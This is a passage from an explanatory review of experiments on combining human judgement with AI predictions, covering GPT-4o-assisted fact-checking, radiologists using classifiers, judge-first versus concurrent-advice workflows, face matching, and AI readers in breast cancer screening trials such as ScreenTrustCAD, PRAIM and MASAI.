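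The same curve shows whether people should see the exact probability. Suppose the system rates some statements at 40% and an equal number at 60%. A designer could show those figures or show 50% for all of them. Exact figures are better if people's average accuracy at 40% and 60% is higher than their accuracy at 50%, as it is wherever the curve bends upwards. A designer can compare many arrangements from one experiment, provided people respond to the probability and not to how the designer chose to reveal it.

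In July 2024, 1,501 people from an online panel each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, then a leading language model. They could also search the web, and they earned money for correct answers. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3%, but people and the model did well on different statements. When GPT-4o gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

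The curve bent upwards, and Agarwal and colleagues used it to choose arrangements for a second experiment that September, with different people. They had published their plan for testing their predictions in advance. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also shows the accuracy of GPT-4o alone.

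| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without GPT-4o's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o decides where it is confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o decides where it is confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

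All the results were within 1.6 points of the accuracy predicted from the first experiment. When people made every decision, showing them GPT-4o's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, which supports showing it to the evaluator. Accuracy was higher still when GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the probability on those remaining statements added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the statements also saved time. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the probability in view, but only 16 to 20 seconds, averaged over all statements, under the two divisions.

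Showing the recommendation may have helped these fact-checkers but not the radiologists because the fact-checkers had more evidence of their own. They could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they shared less evidence with it that could be counted twice. Once the truth of a statement is taken into account, the correlation between people's unaided estimates and GPT-4o's was only 0.13 to 0.20. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that showing the probability did little harm to the quality of people's evidence, even though it reduced their effort. People looked up less when they saw the probability, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%.

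Dividing the work by the system's confidence has a weakness: nobody checks the confident decisions. With GPT-4o, the best division left people about 45% of the statements. If people were right on about 63% of these, as the first experiment suggests, GPT-4o was wrong on roughly one in seven of the statements it decided alone. An organisation can accept this if it keeps people to improve average accuracy, but if it keeps them to catch the system's errors, they would miss the ones it makes with confidence.

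Better systems weaken the case for showing people the output and letting them decide everything. Using the curve from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. People who saw its probability and made every decision would manage 83.0%. The best division of the work would give people about 14% of the statements and reach 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. When the researchers examined 20 statements on which the newer model disagreed with the official answer, they found the answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, which makes it less certain that people would add anything.

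### Combinations and the better of the two

Earlier experiments had suggested that help from an AI system often makes people better at a task, but not as good as the system itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. MIT Sloan (2024) described it as the first large meta-analysis of the question. Its evidence predates most current language models, so it now mainly shows how people used older systems.

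The meta-analysis measures differences in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the system did better alone (0.07 to 0.39). The second result depended heavily on which of the two was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the system, but fell short of the system alone by 0.54 where the system was better.

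One set of experiments in the collection shows the contrast clearly because it used the same procedure and system accuracy for different tasks. The system was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help.

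Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Berger and colleagues found that people adopt only about a third of correct opposing advice, and a person who mostly keeps her own answers will stay close to her own accuracy. She will then fall far short of the system when it is much better than she is, but lose little when she is better. This can't explain all of the gain with the birds, though, because going from 81% to 90% requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

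The collection contains little direct evidence on dividing the work. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned parts of a task to the person and the system in advance. Their average result was 0.22 above the better of the two, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is compatible with a substantial loss. The evidence for a difference between kinds of task is somewhat firmer. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options, and did significantly better than that when people created something such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because creative work often contains routine parts that a person can leave to the system. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses these results to propose choosing the AI's role according to the type of task and the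 relative ability of person and system.

### Whether people can learn to combine

Those who favour independence can cite the radiologists' errors as evidence for their view. The radiologists had useful knowledge and the classifier made useful predictions, but the errors arose when one person had to combine the two in her head. A formula, or a rule like the tie-break scheme, would combine them without double counting, as long as its designer had measured the overlap. The formula's score of 0.88 shows that there was something to gain from combining them.

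The fact-checking results make this reply less persuasive where the work can be divided. A formula that combined people's stated probabilities with GPT-4o's would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best division, but it would have needed a person to judge every statement. People might also change their answers if they knew a formula would adjust them. A radiologist who is 70% sure of a bleed and afraid that the formula will override her answer could enter 95%. Neither study tested how people would behave under such a formula.

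People who favor showing the recommendation reply that training could correct the errors. Ordinary preparation did not eliminate them. The radiologists had read about the classifier's accuracy, seen its output on 50 example patients and learned that it used only the X-ray, and they had to answer questions about this correctly before they began. About 60% had used AI tools at work. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, yet their accuracy barely changed with practice. But nobody taught either group about the particular mistakes they were making, so these results provide little evidence about training that targets those mistakes.

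Such training would have to differ between the two groups. The fact-checkers gave GPT-4o's probability nearly the right weight but were far too confident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on GPT-4o would add only 0.1. The radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well but gave the classifier too little weight. Even so, radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from its predictions, according to a 2026 analysis by Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite. This correlation is a reason to try giving radiologists regular feedback on their accuracy, but it does not prove that feedback would work.

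The other proposed remedy is to display the AI's output better, but the evidence for the familiar displays is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference on average, and the fact-checkers did as well with three levels as with exact probabilities. A hospital could show only the classifier's confident predictions, which helped the radiologists, but they would then know from a blank space that the classifier was unsure. Software could also exaggerate its probabilities to offset people's tendency to underweight them, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit might fade as people learned that the numbers were inflated.

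None of these displays corrects for double counting. To do that, the software would have to show the radiologist how far its prediction should change her own estimate, after allowing for the evidence they both used. In the example of the faint shadow, it would show that she should move from 30% to 25%. It can calculate this only if she has first recorded her estimate of 30%.

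## Does judging first change the decision?

Recording an estimate before seeing the classifier's prediction may itself change what a radiologist decides. She may study the scan more carefully without a prediction to rely on, or she may become attached to her answer once she has entered it. Experiments that compare this workflow with showing the prediction alongside the scan measure both effects together.

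Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, made the comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at one X-ray from each of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An image classifier gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded all their diagnoses for an image, then clicked a button to reveal the classifier's output and could revise their answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had reported it.

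When the classifier flagged a finding, the radiologists with concurrent advice reported it 71% of the time and those who judged first reported it 65% of the time. When it did not, they reported the finding 7% and 8% of the time, respectively. Overall accuracy was 91% with concurrent advice, 90% when judging first and 94% for the classifier alone. Marking every finding absent would have scored 93%, because only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present. The share of reported findings that were actually present is a more useful measure. It was 42% with concurrent advice, 39% when judging first and 52% for the classifier. None of the differences in performance between the two groups was statistically significant.

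The experiment was too small to settle the question. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often the groups agreed with the classifier. The gap between 71% and 65% has a one-sided p-value of 0.07, which is significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. With eight radiologists in one group, one or two unusual readers could account for much of the gap.

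### The jump at the display threshold

Stronger evidence comes from findings that scored close to 60%. The classifier is almost as confident in a finding at 59% as in one at 61%, and on average the two should look about equally suspicious on the X-ray, but only the second gets a red triangle. If readers report findings just above 60% more often than those just below it, the triangle is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it where a rule treats nearly identical cases differently.

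For each workflow, Fogliato and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

share of readers reporting the finding = *a* + *b* × confidence + *j* × flag,

where the flag is 1 if the triangle appears and 0 if it does not. The term *b* captures the gradual rise in reports as the classifier becomes more confident, and *j* is the jump at the threshold. The jump was 0.24 with concurrent advice and 0.11 when judging first, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The raw figures look similar. Between scores just below the threshold (55–59%) and just above it (60–65%), the share of findings reported rose from 20% to 48% with concurrent advice, and from 25% to 40% when judging first.

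The smaller jump, 0.11, is odd because the radiologists who judged first made nearly all their decisions before any triangle appeared. After seeing the output, they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, 47 of them by adding a finding that the classifier had flagged. Unless most of those 47 findings were just above the threshold, most of the jump must have another cause, such as real differences between the findings on either side of the threshold or a straight line that fits the data poorly. The same distortion would affect both groups, so the difference between their jumps, 0.13, is probably a better estimate of the triangle's influence under concurrent advice than the full 0.24.

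Seeing the AI's advice from the start seems to have mattered most for findings that needed no urgent care. Readers with concurrent advice reported 76% of these flagged findings, compared with 65% for readers who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues chose this split after seeing their results, so it needs to be tested again. If the pattern holds up, it would suggest that radiologists look carefully for anything dangerous whether or not they can see the AI's output, and a hospital worried about missed bleeds would have less reason to hide it.

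### Keeping a first answer, or losing it

The 70 revisions are about 5% of the diagnoses that the classifier disputed. The classifier was more accurate than the radiologists, so revising more often would probably have improved their diagnoses. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished task takes effort, and they cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improved the outcome. The radiologists who judged first called the tool useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, and felt that it did less to speed up their work, though both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image.

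Judging first may also make people less inclined to consult a colleague. When readers reported a finding that the classifier had not flagged, those with concurrent advice wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, and those who had judged first wanted one 6% of the time. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. These figures are rough, since some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But a hospital that relies on radiologists to refer their own disputed scans could get fewer referrals under a judge-first workflow. A tie-break scheme avoids this problem by referring every dispute automatically.

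Other people give up a first answer too easily. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system. For each case, every participant gave their own judgement with the system's assessment hidden, and confirmed or modified that assessment with it on screen. One group gave its own judgement first, and the other saw the system's assessment first. In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and in the last case the system's assessment contradicted the evidence. The table shows how many people were right about that case.

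| | Own judgement, assessment off screen | Decision with the wrong assessment in view |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first (74 people) | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Saw the assessment first (76 people) | 36.8% | 34.2% |

The main result, the gap between 66.2% and 36.8%, compares people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment with people who had. It is good evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy and that the effect persists after the advice is removed, but it is little evidence on whether judging first protects the final decision. Once the first group saw the assessment, its accuracy fell by 23 points to 43.2%. The gap between that and the other group's final 36.8% was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

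Few participants accepted the wrong assessment outright (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the other 76). They could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, while the system always gave high or low. Of those who judged first, 32 answered correctly and 10 agreed with the system, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice mostly left people unsure about a case they could have decided correctly. A study that counted only accepted and rejected recommendations would not detect this.

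The second experiment was larger, with 260 people and nine cases, three of which had wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues published their plan in advance, removed the ambiguous statements and asked for people's own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the system to guilt, people who had not yet seen the system's assessment rated the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 among those who had. When the evidence pointed to guilt and the system to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Order again made no detectable difference to decisions made with the advice visible. In the three cases with wrong advice, 31.3% of those who judged first were right every time, compared with 29.5% of the others.

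In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who had seen correct advice before judging got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who had seen no advice. This benefit disappeared in the second experiment, where the evidence was clear enough that people hardly needed help.

Agudo and colleagues recommend that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and somebody else examine any disagreement. Their results fit this proposal better than they fit an ordinary judge-first workflow, in which the same person can revise the decision. People judged more accurately before they saw the system's error, but letting them revise their judgements afterwards lost much of that advantage.

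### Showing advice only after a disagreement

In the veterinary study, each radiologist had to look through 33 findings again to see where the classifier differed. Software could point out the disagreements instead. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the last of its three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition system that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

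The first two experiments let people ask for help. In one, 80 participants could request the system's answer, and did so for 27% of pairs. In the other, 77 participants always saw its answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were, which they did for 13% of pairs. People tended to follow an answer they had asked for, but those who asked for a score were more likely to go against the system, apparently because they already doubted it. Giving people the choice did not significantly change overall accuracy in either experiment.

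In the third experiment, 86 participants each judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 under a judge-first workflow. In the judge-first workflow, participants saw the system's answer only if it contradicted their own, and then decided again. They were right 93.2% of the time under this workflow, compared with about 92.3% with concurrent advice. The difference was not significant, but participants were more accurate under both conditions than without advice.

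Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice less when it contradicts a view they have already formed, and that delaying advice therefore reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Their third experiment supports this less well than their summary suggests. They compared how often people agreed with the system when its answer was visible. Concurrent advice was visible on all the easy pairs, where people would have agreed anyway, but the judge-first workflow showed the answer only on pairs where people had already disagreed with it, so its rate of agreement was bound to be lower. Kokje and colleagues note that agreement was higher under the judge-first workflow when they counted every pair.

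A fairer comparison uses all the pairs and separates those the system got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the share of people's answers that were wrong, calculated from the figures Kokje and colleagues report.

| | First answer, before any advice | Final answer, concurrent advice | Final answer, judge-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 10.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| System wrong | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |

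Concurrent advice moved people's decisions towards the system's, and the judge-first workflow moved them further. Under the judge-first workflow, people corrected more of their mistakes when the system was right and made more new ones when it was wrong. This is the reverse of what advocates of judging first expect. The second row is less certain than the first, because each person saw only three wrong predictions under each arrangement.

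This is probably because people can hardly overlook advice that appears only when they disagree with it. Participants changed 44% of their disputed answers, while the veterinary radiologists changed 5%. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the display alone. The radiologists were professionals with years of experience, and the face matchers were members of the public with a simpler task. Still, evaluators who judge first don't necessarily stick to their answers, and a hospital could influence how often they revise them by changing how it presents disagreements.

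The face matchers revised their answers fairly sensibly. When the system disagreed with them, they adopted its advice 59% of the time if it was correct and 16% of the time if it was wrong. This gives a *d*′ of about 1.2, nearly three times the 0.43 for the pooled data of Berger and colleagues. But the display didn't help when the participant and the system made the same mistake, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs that the system got wrong. No message appeared on those pairs, so the error went uncorrected.

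### How accurate the system has to be

In principle, judging first should help when the system is wrong and hurt when it is right. Suppose it raises accuracy by *G* points on the cases the system gets wrong and lowers it by *L* points on the cases it gets right. If the system is right in a share *m* of cases, judging first improves overall accuracy when

(1 − *m*)*G* > *mL*, or *m* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

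The veterinary study allows a rough calculation for the findings on which experts disagree least, where the standard of correctness is most reliable. When the classifier was wrong, radiologists were right 62% of the time with concurrent advice and 66% when they judged first. When the classifier was right, they were right 96% of the time with concurrent advice and 94% when they judged first. With *G* at 4 and *L* at 2, judging first raises accuracy only if the classifier is right less than two-thirds of the time. The classifier's accuracy over all findings was 94%. The 4-point difference is no larger than its margin of error, so the two-thirds threshold is only illustrative, but the classifier would have had to be much worse for judging first to raise these radiologists' accuracy.

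Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a less accurate system in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

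When the system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three slower designs. The share who chose the right ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 27% in the slower designs, still well below the 49% for people with no AI. Yet accuracy over all the questions was almost the same, at 57% in the slower designs and 56% with the immediate suggestion. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, accuracy on the other questions must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. That puts *G* at 19, *L* at 5 and the break-even point at 79%, close to the system's actual accuracy of 75%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not significant.

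Later papers, including those by Agudo and colleagues and by Fogliato and colleagues, cite this experiment as evidence for judging first. But Buçinca and colleagues reported the three slower designs together and found no significant differences between them, so readers can't tell how much answering first contributed. When the system was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and only people who enjoy demanding thought made significantly more correct choices on the whole task. A hospital that required every radiologist to judge first might therefore mainly help those who already think hard about their scans.

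In the face-matching experiment, both effects were reversed. Judging first lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the system was wrong and raised it by just under 2 when the system was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the system is right more than about 85% of the time. A hospital therefore can't choose the order based on the system's accuracy alone. It also has to know whether the judge-first display makes its staff follow the system less or more in practice.

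### Predicting risk

Experiments on predicting risk give no clearer answer. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a statistical model. For the defendants, they predicted how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Agudo and colleagues report that people were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the model's and could then revise their own. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. Both accounts can be true, since the most accurate arrangement may be only slightly better than the others.

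Green and Chen found that, under every arrangement, people could not accurately judge their own performance or the model's, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better. This may explain why order had so little effect. Asking people to predict first can change how often they follow the model, but it gives them no information about when they should. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton ran a similar experiment in 2021 and, according to *Who Goes First?*, found neither anchoring nor any difference in performance between the two orders.

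### Whether following good advice is a bias

Several of these studies describe the influence of early advice as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number or answer comes first. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the answer, so any influence it had was a mistake. But a radiologist should let a classifier that is right 94% of the time influence her, because its output is evidence about the scan.

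In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) raises this objection to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). In the first, online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The experimenters told them that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice questions to match. They then reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions in the main task, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers who followed the reversed predictions did badly, but they acted reasonably on what the experimenters had told them. Collins would call the model's answer a prior, a starting belief that further evidence can change.

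He also notes that in the second experiment, the arrangements that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice. He argues that when a system is better than its users, people more often give it too little weight than too much. The chest X-ray readers, for example, gave the classifier about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

The objection succeeds against any study that shows only that people do worse with wrong advice than with none, because anyone who listens to a fallible adviser will sometimes be misled. It is weaker against experiments that vary whether people see the case or the advice first. A radiologist with the same scan and the same AI output should reach the same diagnosis whichever she saw first. If her final diagnosis depends on the order, at least one of the two workflows is flawed.

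We can't tell from the order effect alone which workflow distorts judgement. People can anchor on their own first answer, although the judge-first answer is usually assumed to be the sound one. The veterinary radiologists may have done this when they kept 95% of the diagnoses that differed from a more accurate classifier's. Order can also affect how carefully people look. If a radiologist examines the scan less carefully because the AI's output is already there, she has less evidence of her own, so she can do worse even if she correctly weighs everything she has.

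The jump at 60% is harder to defend as a sensible use of information, because a score of 61% is barely different from one of 59%. But it isn't clearly irrational. Fogliato and colleagues had warned the radiologists that the confidence scores might not be true probabilities, so they could reasonably have used the triangle to decide which scores to take seriously. It was also a convenient shortcut with 33 findings to check on every image, although it treats scores of 61% and 99% alike. If the triangle causes most of the trouble, a hospital could show only the scores, or set a different threshold for each type of finding as Fogliato and colleagues suggest, without changing the order of work.

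## Separate and joint reading in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening kept first readings separate long before hospitals had AI. In double reading, two radiologists each examine a mammogram without knowing what the other decided. If both call it normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, two or more radiologists look at the images together in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Unlike the second reader in the tie-break scheme, the radiologists at the meeting can see and discuss all the earlier verdicts.

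The second reading finds cancers that the first misses. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers caught 63.5% of cancers (their sensitivity) and cleared 97.7% of women without cancer (their specificity). The combined reading caught 74.0% and cleared 97.8%. But two specialists must read each image, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading.

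A hospital can use AI at several points in this process. The AI can act as a separate reader, whose flag sends an image to the meeting just as a radiologist's would. It can sort images by risk, so that only the riskiest get two readings. It can also mark suspicious regions for the radiologist as she reads. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, found variants of all these. Another option, a kind of judge-first workflow, is to show an alert only if the radiologist calls an image normal and the AI rates it as highly suspicious.

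### AI as a separate reader

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested AI as a separate reader. Their study, ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women who attended screening at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict or the AI's. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, it went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see the AI's score and the region it had marked. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which women would have reached the meeting under four arrangements of readers, and what happened to those women.

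| First readers | Sent to the meeting | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased the number of cancers found by 4% (95% interval 0 to 9%) and reduced recalls by 4%. Per 100,000 women, it would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 meetings. Even if each meeting took two radiologists five times as long as a single reading, the extra meetings would take about 16% of the time saved. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation on 275,900 cases, also found that more cases would need a meeting or an arbitrator, but that radiologists' total work would fall by 30 to 45%.

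The cancers that each reader missed support the argument for separate judgements. Of the 269 cancers, the AI missed 23 that at least one radiologist had flagged, and it flagged 19 that both radiologists had called normal. The meeting then removed most of the false alarms from the extra flags, so 4,286 of the 6,002 women went home without further tests.

In the row for the AI alone, two radiologists still decided whom to recall, and they knew how two colleagues had read the image. A hospital that dropped both of those first readers would not have their readings, and one that replaced only the second reader would have just one. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made the radiologists at the meeting more likely to dismiss images that only the AI had flagged. If so, the study underestimates how many cancers the AI could help find, but it may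 also underestimate how many women the hospital would recall.

The study also cannot show how many cancers all three readings missed, because women with three normal readings had no biopsy. Its statistical test was lenient too. Dembrower and colleagues decided in advance to accept detecting up to 15% fewer cancers, because earlier research had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists. The confidence interval for the AI alone runs from 7% fewer cancers detected than by two radiologists to 4% more.

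### How the meeting treated the AI's flags

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of 54,991 women by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, grouped the images by which readers had flagged them.

| Flagged by | Images | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
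| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist alone as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet it found twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI, from a third as many recalls. It recalled more than half of the women flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI, and found cancer in one of every 40 of those recalled.

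This may be because radiologists trust each other more than software, and Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the meeting relied on the two differently. They also suggest, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the signs of cancer may have been harder for a radiologist to see in the images the AI flagged. A radiologist who had flagged an image might also have been at the meeting to argue for it, whereas the AI provided only a score and an outline.

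The high yield from the AI's flags doesn't prove that the radiologists at the meeting should have acted on more of them. If they picked out the 86 most suspicious of the 1,886 images, the women they selected would have cancer much more often than the 1,800 they dismissed. To know whether they dismissed too many, researchers need to follow the dismissed women and count the cancers that appear later, which Dembrower and colleagues plan to do.

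The meeting recalled 623 women whose images the AI had not flagged and found 18 cancers, or one for every 35 recalls. When the AI had flagged the image, it found one for every 3.4 recalls. The meeting could have spared hundreds of women a recall by giving more weight to the AI's normal readings, but it would have missed some of the 18 cancers.

A hospital could hide which reader had flagged an image until the people at the meeting had formed a provisional view. This would make the meeting itself judge-first, but ScreenTrustCAD did not test this approach.

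Consensus meetings have another weakness that hiding the source would not fix. They can correct a false alarm from any reader, but they can correct a miss only if another reader has flagged the image. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in eye screening by simulating the tie-break scheme with an AI and retina specialists. For diabetic eye disease, the scheme corrected 65 to 70 of the AI's 72 false alarms, depending on which specialists took part, but only 17 to 20 of its 37 misses. For age-related macular degeneration, on which specialists agreed less, it corrected 2 to 20 of 67 misses.

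### An alert after a normal reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study in which 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their list before they opened the images. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI placed it among the 1.5% most suspicious, an alert appeared with the region outlined. The radiologist could then keep or change the reading.

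Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their reading after 1,077 of these alerts (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

Radiologists also disagreed with the AI's normal tag on 8,032 examinations, which they sent to a consensus meeting. This led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three after an alert. The disagreement mattered a great deal for those 20 women, but it was an inefficient way to find cancer.

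The radiologists in PRAIM seem much readier to follow the AI than those at the ScreenTrustCAD meeting in Stockholm. About 24% of the PRAIM alerts led to a recall, compared with 4.6% of the images that only the AI flagged in ScreenTrustCAD. But the PRAIM alerts were also more reliable. About 9% of them led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% of the images that only the AI flagged in ScreenTrustCAD. The ScreenTrustCAD system flagged 5.7% of all mammograms, nearly four times the share that triggered an alert in PRAIM. Radiologists may have responded to the reliability of the alert as much as to its timing.

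Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts, which may be slightly too strong. The other radiologist could have flagged some of them, and a radiologist who didn't expect an alert might have read more carefully. Still, 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the total gain the study estimated. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

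The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four views at once. The AI group therefore contained more easy cases. Before adjustment, its detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 and its recall rate was 44.5, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to account for this. They then ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found almost no effect, which is reassuring, though random assignment would have avoided the problem.

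More than half the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

PRAIM also can't show what the alert would achieve if the first reading were fully independent, because a radiologist who saw no tag could infer that the AI had not found the image clearly normal. The median reading took 16 seconds for tagged images and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a suspicious rating. Some of this difference must be because the tagged images were easier to read, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag itself may make radiologists less likely to recall a woman.

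### Sorting and marks

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the only one of the three that assigned women at random. In one group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. While reading, the radiologists could see the score and, on the higher-scoring images, the regions the AI had marked as suspicious. The other group had ordinary double reading without AI.

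*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, collects the trial's results. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9 to 51%), and radiologists did 44% less reading. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, 2.2% were recalled with AI and 2.0% without, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

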